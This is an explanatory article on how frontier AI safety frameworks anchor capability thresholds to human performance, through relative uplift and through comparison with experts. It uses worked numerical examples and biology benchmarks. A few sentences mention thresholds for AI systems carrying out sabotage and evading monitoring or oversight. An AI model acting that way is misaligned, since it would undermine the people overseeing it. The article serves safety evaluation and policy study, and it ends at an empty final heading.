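# Relative uplift and absolute performance as anchors for AI capability thresholds

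## What a capability threshold is and how it refers to people

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer is to apply stronger safeguards. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, set thresholds for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, mainly help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Most of these thresholds describe the ability by reference to people, and that human reference is the threshold's anchor. A relative uplift anchor compares what people can do with the model and what they can do without it. An absolute performance anchor compares the model's own performance with that of a class of people, such as biologists with doctorates. The two anchors can give different results for the same model, because a model that performs worse than any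 specialist may still help a beginner a great deal, and a model that outperforms specialists on a test may add little to what a particular user gets done.

### Safety frameworks and the if-then rule

Developers publish their thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines such a framework as a set of protocols, typically if-then commitments, for the measures a developer will take when its systems reach predefined thresholds. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to write their own at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, lists twelve published frameworks in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of them with capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53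 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and signatories of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice commit to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities.

Under an if-then rule, if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example. The "if" part, or tripwire, is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" part is that the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone could use to run it and remove its restrictions)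 where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even store the model until it can.

Part of the appeal of capability thresholds is political. People who expect dangerous models soon can sign the same commitment as people who never expect them, because the sceptics believe it will require little of them beyond testing.

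A developer may still be able to release a model that crosses a capability threshold, depending on its safeguards. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two thresholds that apply in sequence. An enabling capability threshold marks abilities that could make extreme harm possible without additional safeguards. Developers then use a deployment threshold to judge whether the safeguards have brought the remaining risk low enough. Relative uplift and absolute performance are anchors for the enabling capability threshold.

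The rule has also become less strict than in the Carnegie example. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe how the company dropped that commitment in February 2026 and turned some of its safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that a developer that slows down alone falls behind less careful ones. They also note that an escape clause in the older text had already made the promise conditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 2026, still pairs each threshold with safeguards in a table, with one column for the company's own plans and another for what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

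### Why capability stands in for risk

A developer ultimately wants to limit risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In principle, it could define the limit in those terms, as aviation regulators do when they set acceptable probabilities of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Regulators can estimate these probabilities from long records of failures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that AI developers mostly cannot do the same because they lack the historical data, models may contribute to harm in new ways, and much depends on how people and institutions respond.

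A developer could instead base thresholds on computing power, which is easy to measure and has so far risen with capability. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and a large model may have only harmless skills. Capability is more closely tied to harm than computation is, and it is easier to measure than risk.

The drawback of this compromise is that a statement about ability leaves out how many people would misuse it, what materials they could get, and what would stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact. An anchor supplies part of that link. A score of 80% on a virology test means little for safety unless readers also know what people with that score can do, or what a person with access to the model can now do that they couldn't do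 before.

### The parts of a threshold

A threshold with a relative uplift anchor has five parts: the actor, the task, the baseline, how much the model must help, and how reliably the actor must succeed. Amazon's threshold for weapons, as METR reproduces it, includes all five in one sentence. The actor is a non-expert in the subject, the task is to produce and deploy a weapon, the baseline is publicly available research and tools, the amount of help is "material uplift", and the actor must be able to succeed "reliably".

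Changing any part changes the threshold. If the baseline moves from a library to a library plus last year's AI models, the same new model adds less. Developers make a related adjustment when they consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If "reliably" means nine successes in ten, far fewer models qualify than if it means one in ten, although a malicious person may need only one success.

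The amount is usually the vaguest part. The biological thresholds in METR's collection describe it with the words "significantly", "meaningful" and "material", and no developer attaches a number to them. xAI does give a number in this area, a limit of one answer in twenty on restricted questions, but it measures the safeguard, specifically how well the model refuses. Developers give numbers more readily when they measure cost or speed. For example, Magic, which builds coding models, specifies a tenfold fall in the cost of certain cyberattacks.

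An absolute performance anchor specifies a task, a standard of reliability, and a class of people for the model to match. Unlike a relative uplift anchor, it doesn't specify an assisted person, a baseline, or an amount of uplift.

### Novices, experts and expert teams

Frameworks mostly use three such classes of people, or human tiers: novices, experts and expert teams. A novice is rarely a complete layperson. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. An expert usually has a doctorate in a related field, and Microsoft defines the term this way. An expert team also has money, time and a mix of specialisms. For novel weapons, Anthropic's current policy gives an unusually specific description of the team, as a programme with millions of dollars and the support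 of recent PhDs from leading international programmes.

Each tier covers a wide range of skill. A second-year student and a graduate with three years in a laboratory might both count as novices, though they would perform very differently without AI. More confusingly, a tier can describe either the person the model helps or the standard the model must meet. In one of Microsoft's thresholds, the expert is the person the model helps, but when a threshold refers to a model that replaces a human researcher, the researcher is the standard. The word "expert" is therefore not enough to tell whether a threshold is anchored to relative uplift or absolute performance.

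### Four quantities

Four quantities distinguish these comparisons. Each is a success rate on one defined task under stated conditions, though a quality score would also work.

- *u* is a person's success with the baseline tools.
- *a* is the same person's success with the model.
- *m* is the success of the model alone.
- *e* is the success of the reference tier, for example experts.

A relative uplift anchor compares *a* with *u*, and the difference, *a* − *u*, is the uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the most common meaning of uplift as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. A person may also improve through practice or extra effort, which would not count as uplift. An absolute performance anchor compares *m* with *e*. The assisted level compares *a* with a fixed bar, regardless of *u*.

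Filling in a tax return, with invented numbers throughout, shows how the three differ. A return counts as right if it has no error that changes the tax due. Suppose that accountants get 95% of returns right (*e*) and that a model working alone from a folder of scanned papers gets 70% right (*m*). The relative threshold is an uplift of at least 25 percentage points, the assisted level is 75%, and the absolute threshold is the accountants' 95%.

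| Who files | *u* | *a* | Uplift | Relative threshold | Assisted level | Absolute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time filer | 30% | 80% | 50 points | met | met | not met |
| Filer with ten years' practice | 78% | 82% | 4 points | not met | met | not met |
| Filer with disordered records | 5% | 35% | 30 points | met | not met | not met |

The practised filer reaches the assisted level, but was already above it without the model. The filer with disordered records improves a lot with the model but still gets most returns wrong. As a ratio, that improvement is the largest, a factor of seven compared with less than three for the first-time filer. A threshold therefore also has to specify whether "how much" means a difference or a multiple.

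The last column is the same in every row because *m* and *e* do not depend on who is filing. A better model that gets 97% of complete folders right would meet the absolute threshold for every filer, but the filer with disordered records may stay at 35% because half the papers never reach the model. People can also lower *a* below *m* by overruling correct answers, or raise it above *m* by catching mistakes, so neither quantity can be computed from the other.

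People confuse the assisted level with uplift because, for a group whose *u* is known and constant, a bar on *a* amounts to requiring a certain uplift. If *u* is 30%, for example, a bar of 75% requires a gain of 45 points. This equivalence no longer holds once the group or its baseline tools change. People also confuse the assisted level with the absolute anchor, because the bar for *a* is often set at expert performance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes this practice. If a novice with a model performs well below expert level on key technical tasks, developers may take that as evidence that an important obstacle remains. This compares *a* with *e* and uses neither *u* nor *m*.

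Some formulations deliberately combine measures. The Carnegie Endowment essay describes an ideal experiment in which determined, reasonably talented people without deep expertise try to make a weapon using a model and basic equipment. The experiment would test whether they succeed a reasonably high percentage of the time, which depends on their absolute performance with the model, and whether they outperform similar people without it, which depends on uplift. A model could meet one criterion but not the other.

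### The threshold and the evidence for it

A capability threshold is a statement about what a model can do or make possible. Developers judge whether the statement is true from tests that only approximate what it describes. Nobody can test a weapons threshold directly, because that would involve making and releasing weapons.

Descriptions of those tests often use four terms. A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. It measures *m*, and also *e* if human experts take the same test. In red teaming, experts act as attackers or malicious users and probe what they can get out of a model. The result is often more a judgement than a success rate. A control group is a set of participants who attempt a task without the model, so their results estimate *u*. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants either to a group that uses the model or to the control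 group. Skill and motivation then differ between the groups only by chance, so the gap in their results estimates *a* − *u*.

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "relative capability assessment" for a comparison of a new model with an older one, typically on benchmarks. Despite the word "relative", this assessment does not measure uplift, because it does not test people working with the model's help.

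For hands-on work, *m* may not exist. A model can only give instructions unless someone connects it to laboratory equipment, so testers use written substitutes, such as questions about what went wrong in a procedure. These substitutes need few resources. The Forum reports that developers can finish automated benchmark comparisons within days, whereas trials with human participants take so many resources that running one for every model may not be feasible.

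The cheap tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. As the Carnegie Endowment essay explains, testers make them easier than the real task, so a model that does badly is unlikely to have the capability. A model that does well may still lack it. Clumsy prompting can also hide an ability, and a model that has memorised similar questions can appear to have an ability it lacks. For these reasons, a developer can leave a buffer by applying the safeguards when tests suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

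Anthropic's experience suggests that the available evidence can fall far short of showing whether a model has crossed a threshold. In announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It could therefore no longer use those tests to argue that risk was low, but the results did not establish that risk was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

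Thresholds that don't measure uplift can have the same difficulty. Until that revision, Anthropic also had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers, which compares *m* with *e*. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments more subjective than the company would like.

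## Thresholds based on how much AI help adds

A relative uplift anchor can compare people's success rate with the model, *a*, to their success rate with the baseline tools, *u*, in two ways. The difference, *a* − *u*, is the extra share of attempts that succeed with the model. The ratio, *a* / *u*, is the factor by which the model multiplies the success rate. A model that changes nothing has a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. The difference and the ratio can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

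### Difference and ratio

Suppose model A raises people's success rate at one task from 1% to 4%, and model B raises their success rate at another from 40% to 70%.

| Model | *u* | *a* | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% | 4 | 3 points | 30 |
| B | 40% | 70% | 1.75 | 30 points | 300 |

Model A ranks higher by ratio and model B by difference, which is possible only because their baselines differ. If the same people attempt the same task with the same tools, *u* is the same for both models, and the model with the higher *a* ranks higher on both measures. A developer that compares versions of its own model against one control group can therefore use either measure.

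The choice between a ratio and a difference matters when one threshold has to cover several tasks or groups. If people succeed 1% of the time without AI, a threshold of "twice the success rate" is met at 2%, while a threshold of "25 percentage points more" is met at 26%. If they start at 40%, the thresholds are met at 80% and 65% respectively. The two are equal only for a starting rate of 25%.

The difference is the natural measure for estimating harm, because the expected harm a model adds is the number of attempts, times *a* − *u*, times the harm per success. A fourfold improvement on a task that few people try and almost nobody completes may add little harm. The ratio is more useful when nobody knows the number of attempts but there is a record of past successes. If some kind of attack has succeeded once a century, and people keep trying at the same rate, a ratio of 4 implies one success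 every 25 years. Both calculations assume that the model doesn't change how many people try, which is doubtful, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to manage.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio, which they write as U, as the main metric for AI safety. They argue that it is easy to understand and, because it has no units, works equally well for accuracy, speed and quality scores. But the ratio still depends on how the outcome is scored. Model B multiplies the success rate by 1.75 and halves the failure rate, from 60% to 30%, so a researcher who counted errors would report a factor of two. With quality scores, the ratio depends on where the scale starts. A rise from 10 points to 20 is a factor of two, but if graders had given everyone ten extra points for handing in a complete answer, the same ten-point rise would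 go from 20 to 30, a factor of 1.5.

The ratio also cannot exceed 1 / *u*, because *a* cannot exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. People who already succeed more than 20% of the time cannot show an effect that large, however good the model is. Model B would fall far short of 5 despite adding 300 successes per 1,000 attempts.

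The ratio becomes infinite when the baseline is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest scrutiny, because the model has enabled people to do a task they could not do at all without it. The flag is sensible, but the ratio is infinite whether 1% or 90% of the assisted people succeed. A zero in a small trial is also weak evidence that the true rate is zero. If none of ten people in a control group succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Some of the published trials the paper lists had only eight or ten people per group.

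### What the current wordings fix and leave open

Most developers use some version of the same biological threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly enables people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes this as the industry's emerging consensus.

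The table shows this wording alongside four company thresholds: Anthropic's for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, the High biological and chemical threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the outcome for less skilled actors in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and the first uplift level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

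| | Who gets help | Task | Baseline | Amount of help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | People with limited scientific expertise | Obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat | Other available resources | "Significantly" | Not stated |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | Create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | "Significantly" | Not stated |
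| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited use of tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" | Able to create the threat, no rate given |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Complex chemical or biological workflows | Existing resources, in uplift studies | "Substantially" | Able to succeed, no rate given |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios that the framework does not list | No generative AI | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated |

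The Forum acknowledges that "significant" is ambiguous, so developers have to use their own judgement and their findings are hard to compare. It suggests that the industry agree on a meaning. The Forum's own explanation makes the term even broader, because it counts any assistance that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled person would need. A model that halves the time needed by someone who would have succeeded anyway fits that description, but gives no uplift in success rate unless there is a deadline.

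#### Anthropic

Anthropic specifies who is helped and the outcome, but not a baseline, a time limit or a success rate. An earlier version, which the Forum's brief reproduces, compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with online resources from 2023. It assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, has none of these details for non-novel weapons.

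Without a stated baseline, "significantly help" can be read in two ways. A model that accurately recites a textbook helps a beginner a lot compared with having no resources, but hardly at all compared with having the textbook. Only the second comparison measures uplift over existing resources. The thresholds also differ in which stages the help must cover. The Forum's consensus refers to help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a threat, while Anthropic's wording refers to help with making or obtaining a weapon *and* deploying it. A model that helps with only one stage could therefore meet the Forum's threshold but not a literal reading of Anthropic's.

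Anthropic also uses a relative measure to judge safeguards. It recommends that any developer whose model crosses this threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing its weights. Whether safeguards are necessary and whether they are good enough therefore both depend on the word "significantly", which is undefined. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle such questions, so it relies on written arguments that reviewers can assess.

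#### OpenAI

OpenAI gives the most complete baseline of the five. In May 2026, in a post about new legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The threshold asks for "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and counterfactual here means in comparison with what they could do without the model. That is a relative uplift anchor. But the assistance must also be of a kind that "enables them to create" a known threat, which sets an assisted level. In symbols, a model has to meet two conditions:

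- *a* − *u* is at least some amount *d*, so the help is meaningful.
- *a* is at least some level *L*, so the novice can actually do it.

OpenAI gives no number for *d* or *L*. With *d* at 25 points and *L* at 50%, model B from the earlier example would meet both conditions and model A neither. A model that raises success from 5% to 35% would meet only the first, and one that raises it from 60% to 70% would meet only the second. Whether a model meets the threshold therefore depends heavily on how often a person must succeed to count as "enabled". A company might reasonably say that someone who fails 24 times in 25 has not been enabled, but a government worried about many attempts, or about a single catastrophic success, might disagree.

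OpenAI's framework also tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that the actor could not cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. If that is true of novices, *u* is close to zero and their uplift is about equal to their assisted level, so the two conditions differ less. They differ more in testing, because some novices can do the easier stand-in tasks unaided.

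#### Meta

The standard in Meta's 2025 framework was whether a model could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Since April 2026, it has mainly been whether a model could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta defines the first as being an essential controlling factor in an outcome and the second as being a material factor. The older standard comes close to requiring that *u* be zero, since the outcome would not happen without the model.

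The new standard is easier to meet and, taken literally, does not require uplift. If a group finds the same missing fact in a textbook and in a model's answer, the model may well be a material factor in what the group does next, even though the textbook alone would have been enough. Meta writes that it defines its weapons thresholds by the level of uplift, so it presumably intends a comparison, but its definition of the key term doesn't contain one. Like OpenAI, Meta also refers to an assisted level of performance, since in its scenario small cells acquire enough scientific capability "to succeed" at complex workflows.

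#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, and it was still the newest edition in September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). In the 2025 wording that the Forum collected, the company asked whether a model could "significantly assist" a poorly resourced actor and so substantially increase the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The current test is whether the uplift results in additional expected harm at severe scale, with no adjective qualifying the uplift itself.

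This is the only one of the five thresholds that connects the amount of help to its consequences. A small uplift can count if the harm is large enough. If each success with model A did twenty times as much damage as each success with model B, A's three points would add twice as much expected harm per attempt as B's thirty. Applying this threshold requires estimating the number of attempts and the harm from each, and the difficulty of those estimates is what led developers to prefer capability thresholds over risk thresholds. Google DeepMind does not put a number on "severe", whereas OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

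The framework describes people by their resources but not their skill, so a trained biologist with little money falls within the threshold while a wealthy amateur may not. In 2026, Google DeepMind also added a lower level for uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains in an update that the company wants to spot less extreme risks sooner.

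### The argument for measuring the change

The case for a relative uplift anchor has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Harm comes from people using models.
2. Safeguards should answer to the change a model makes in what those people can do.
3. Therefore, thresholds should measure that change.

Vaccaro and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They argue that the usual safety tests leave out the user. Benchmarks test the model alone. Scores on many safety benchmarks also rise with general capability, so a company can present ordinary progress as progress in safety. When people take part in testing, they mostly grade the model's answers. Red teaming comes closer to testing how people use a model, but it typically ends once the model produces something harmful, so testers rarely find out whether anyone could act on the answer or whether a search engine would have supplied it.

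#### Does harm come from people using models?

Measuring uplift assumes that the AI is helping a person cause harm. That holds for weapons, fraud and most cyberattacks, the areas in which developers use uplift wordings, but not for every threshold in the same frameworks. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, where the danger is that the system itself carries out sabotage, deliberately or inadvertently. There is no assisted person in that scenario, so *a* and *u* have no meaning. The same is true of Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to get around oversight.

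Highly autonomous misuse is a less obvious exception. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes a model that, connected to equipment, could complete the whole process of making a threat "without human intervention". A person may still have set the goal, and their uplift can be enormous, but they contribute so little that *a* is nearly equal to *m*, the success of the model alone. Uplift still correctly describes the harm, but a trial with human participants would add little to a test of the model.

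The premise is also incomplete in a way that matters for known weapons. The Forum warns that help with information may not be enough, because an attacker still has to find a laboratory and dangerous materials. A model that greatly improves an attacker's planning may therefore add little to their ability to carry out the attack. The Forum concludes that developers should use the consensus threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, together with other thresholds.

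#### Should safeguards answer to the change?

A refusal takes away only the model's help. If a developer's safeguards worked perfectly, the user would be back at *u*, so *a* − *u* is the most that safeguards on that model can prevent. Safeguards also hinder useful work. Google DeepMind considers the harm to innovation when it recommends a level of security, and Meta plans work to avoid blocking legitimate cybersecurity requests. Strict safeguards on a model that adds nothing would hinder useful work without preventing any harm.

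This reasoning works only if *u* is what the person would achieve after a refusal, and the person may turn to another company's model. Uplift measured against a baseline without AI then overstates what one developer's safeguards can prevent. Google DeepMind therefore uses two comparisons. It measures uplift against a world without generative AI to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are equally capable and poorly protected, Google DeepMind judges that its own release probably adds little risk. A model can therefore cross the threshold and still be released with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise have needed.

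If every developer counts only marginal risk, and each new model adds a little to what the others already offer, no single release looks responsible for a total change that may be large. Anthropic argues that the risk from the whole ecosystem is what matters to society. Marginal risk may therefore be a reasonable guide to one company's decisions, but not to the industry's. Baselines fixed at a past date, such as 2021 or 2023, count the cumulative change, but they attribute to one model what many models made possible.

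#### Should thresholds measure it?

Even if both premises hold, developers may not be able to measure the change well enough to act on it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this and devote most of their paper to the problem. They recommend that each study test people alone (*u*), the model alone (*m*), and people with the model (*a*). With all three, researchers can tell whether the user contributes anything. The paper's synergy ratio, *a* divided by the larger of *u* and *m*, is above 1 only if the person and the model do better together than either does alone. For the first-time tax filer in the earlier example, with *u* at 30%, *m* at 70% and *a* at 80%, the uplift ratio is 2.7 but the synergy ratio is only 1.14, because the model could achieve most of the gain without the filer.

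Results on a harmless proxy task are useful only if they predict results on the real one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, and accepting a proxy only if it predicts results on similar tasks. Their standards for this are low and not quite consistent. The main text gives the example of requiring a proxy to explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on other tasks. The appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, which in a simple linear relationship means explaining only about 6% of the variation. A proxy that barely met either standard would leave most of the variation in results on the dangerous task unexplained.

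Trial size is a further obstacle. The paper recommends enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, on the grounds that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The number needed depends heavily on the baseline. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needs about 28 people per group to detect a rise from 10% to 50%, but about 470 per group to detect a rise from 1% to 5%, which is the same ratio. Thresholds concern tasks that novices almost never manage alone, and these require the largest trials. A smaller study that finds no significant difference does not show that a model is safe. To establish safety, Vaccaro and colleagues call for an equivalence test, in which researchers show that any effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

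A trial also measures how much AI helps the average participant, while the concern is a determined attacker. The paper therefore recommends varying the conditions most likely to increase uplift, such as training in using the model, better tools, and repeated sessions so that people can learn what works.

Because trials are too slow to repeat for every new model, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, with a regression of the form

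U ≈ β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Each coefficient β measures how much uplift rose with the score on one benchmark in past trials. Developers would run trials with people only occasionally, or when the predicted uplift passes a set limit. The idea is attractive, but there is little data to fit the equation to. The paper's review lists nine public evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks. Four do not report how many people took part, and only one released its data. The equation would also have to extrapolate from older models to stronger ones. A developer that relied on it would be judging a relative threshold almost entirely from the model's own performance.

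## Thresholds based on the model matching human experts

A model meets an absolute performance anchor when its success working alone, *m*, is at least as high as the success of a specified tier of human expertise, *e*, on the same task (*m* ≥ *e*). The anchor is absolute only in that it leaves out how well people perform with the model's help, and it still depends on human performance. If a developer recruits better experts for the comparison, *e* rises and the threshold becomes harder to meet, even though the model and the task are the same.

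OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, sets two thresholds of this kind for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. A model reaches the middle tier when its impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on complex, sustained tasks, and the top tier when it is superior to "the most expert humans" on most complex projects. Both tiers also require skill at evading monitoring. An absolute anchor suits this risk because there is no assisted user whose uplift could be measured.

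Developers also compare models with experts to gather evidence for thresholds that don't mention matching an expert. OpenAI's High biological threshold concerns help for novices, but in its written tests for this threshold, the company compares the model's score with experts' scores. How a developer makes that comparison therefore matters for these thresholds too.

### Thresholds that name a task but no human tier

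Some thresholds require *m* to reach a fixed level on a stated task without comparing the model's performance to anyone's, so they don't use *e*. OpenAI words its Critical threshold for cybersecurity this way. A model meets it if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on previously unknown flaws) of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

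OpenAI has applied this threshold to several models. It placed GPT-5.6 below Critical because the model could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on its own. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra, and was tightening security while it continued testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that by September, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, and that the company had concluded the model met the threshold. OpenAI did not need to know how well human hackers would have done to reach that conclusion, but it did have to judge whether success against the systems tested showed an ability to attack "many" others.

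The Critical threshold for biology can also be met in two ways. A model may enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, which is about helping a person. Or it may be possible to connect the model to tools and equipment so that it completes "the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" of a "regulated or novel" threat without human intervention. Several details of this second clause affect which models it covers:

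- Because the model only has to be connectable to equipment, the threshold depends partly on laboratory automation. Better robots could bring an unchanged model over it.
- The cycle must be "full", so one step that needs a person keeps a model below the threshold, however well it does the others. But "and/or" allows either engineering or synthesis to count alone.
- "Regulated" threats include known ones, so the model does not have to invent anything.
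- The clause gives no success rate, time limit or cost. A model that fails nine times in ten and works more slowly than any specialist could arguably meet it. A model that plans better than every specialist but needs a technician for one step would not.

OpenAI could watch Astra carry out complete attacks on software, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test in biology. OpenAI instead gave Astra four prediction tasks related to biological design and set the pass marks based on internal discussion and outside experts' advice. Astra fell short on all four. The tasks test a skill needed for design, but they cannot show whether a model could carry out a whole process unaided.

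A later exercise matched the wording of the clause more closely. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory project that would have taken several weeks in reality. Working with harmless organisms, GPT-6.2 Astra had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, and nobody steered it once a run had started. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning, so even a clear success would not settle whether the model had crossed the threshold.

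A threshold that requires the model to work alone may also be reached too late. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, makes this objection to the High cybersecurity threshold, which requires a model to automate operations or the discovery of flaws. It argues that AI could "massively boost humans" before it automates their work. In that case, *a* − *u* would be large while *m* was still below the required level.

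### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known comparison of AI models with biological experts is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), made by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, some with images. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions and reviewed each other's. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A random guess therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of earning credit with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

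To measure *e*, SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts, who answered questions in their own specialties and scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them (about 34 people) on those questions in early 2025, according to an essay published by METR. Matching the questions to each expert's specialty made the comparison harder for the model, since a virologist who works on one family of viruses may know little about another. It also meant that the experts did not all take the same test.

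In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) showed how quickly models had reached this level. He tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 ten times each on eight biology benchmarks. The top score on the text-only questions from the virology test rose more than fourfold over the period, and o3 scored about twice as high as the experts.

Current models are further ahead. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5, higher than any expert's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore every expert. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 55.8% for Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models across its biology benchmarks, with no distinct step up.

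SecureBio has also written a harder test, World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the model's score as 68%, again higher than any expert tested. The leading models exceed any reasonable definition of the expert tier on written questions of this kind, but the choice of definition still matters for tests where the results are closer.

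### What counts as matching an expert

"Matches an expert" doesn't specify which expert, or how the expert and the model each took the test. OpenAI's four written tests for the High biological threshold show how much these details can matter. OpenAI calls the pass mark on each test an indicative threshold, and reaching it suggests that the model may have crossed the capability threshold.

| Test | Human reference | Pass mark | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
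|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | Experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

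#### Average, percentile or best

On the virology test, a model that scored 25% would beat the average expert but fall short of the 80th percentile. The choice of expert level can also change when a model crosses the threshold. The o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists in early 2025, but no OpenAI model outscored all of them until GPT-5.5, about a year later.

Matching the experts' most common answer is a different standard from matching an individual expert, because the most common answer combines many people's knowledge. If five experts each get 70% of a set of true-or-false questions right, and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. A model can therefore outperform every individual expert and still fall short of a threshold based on their majority vote.

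A threshold set at the best expert's score may depend on one unusual participant, even though it sounds like the strictest option. On World-Class Bio, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. An expert who answers only two questions and gets both right scores 100%, which no model is likely to beat.

#### Total score or every part

Suppose experts score 60% on each of three parts of a task, and a model scores 90%, 90% and 15%. The model's average is 65%, so it matches the experts overall but falls short on the third part. OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control explicitly allows for such "relative strengths and weaknesses", but the biological clause about a full cycle does not.

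#### Attempts and refusals

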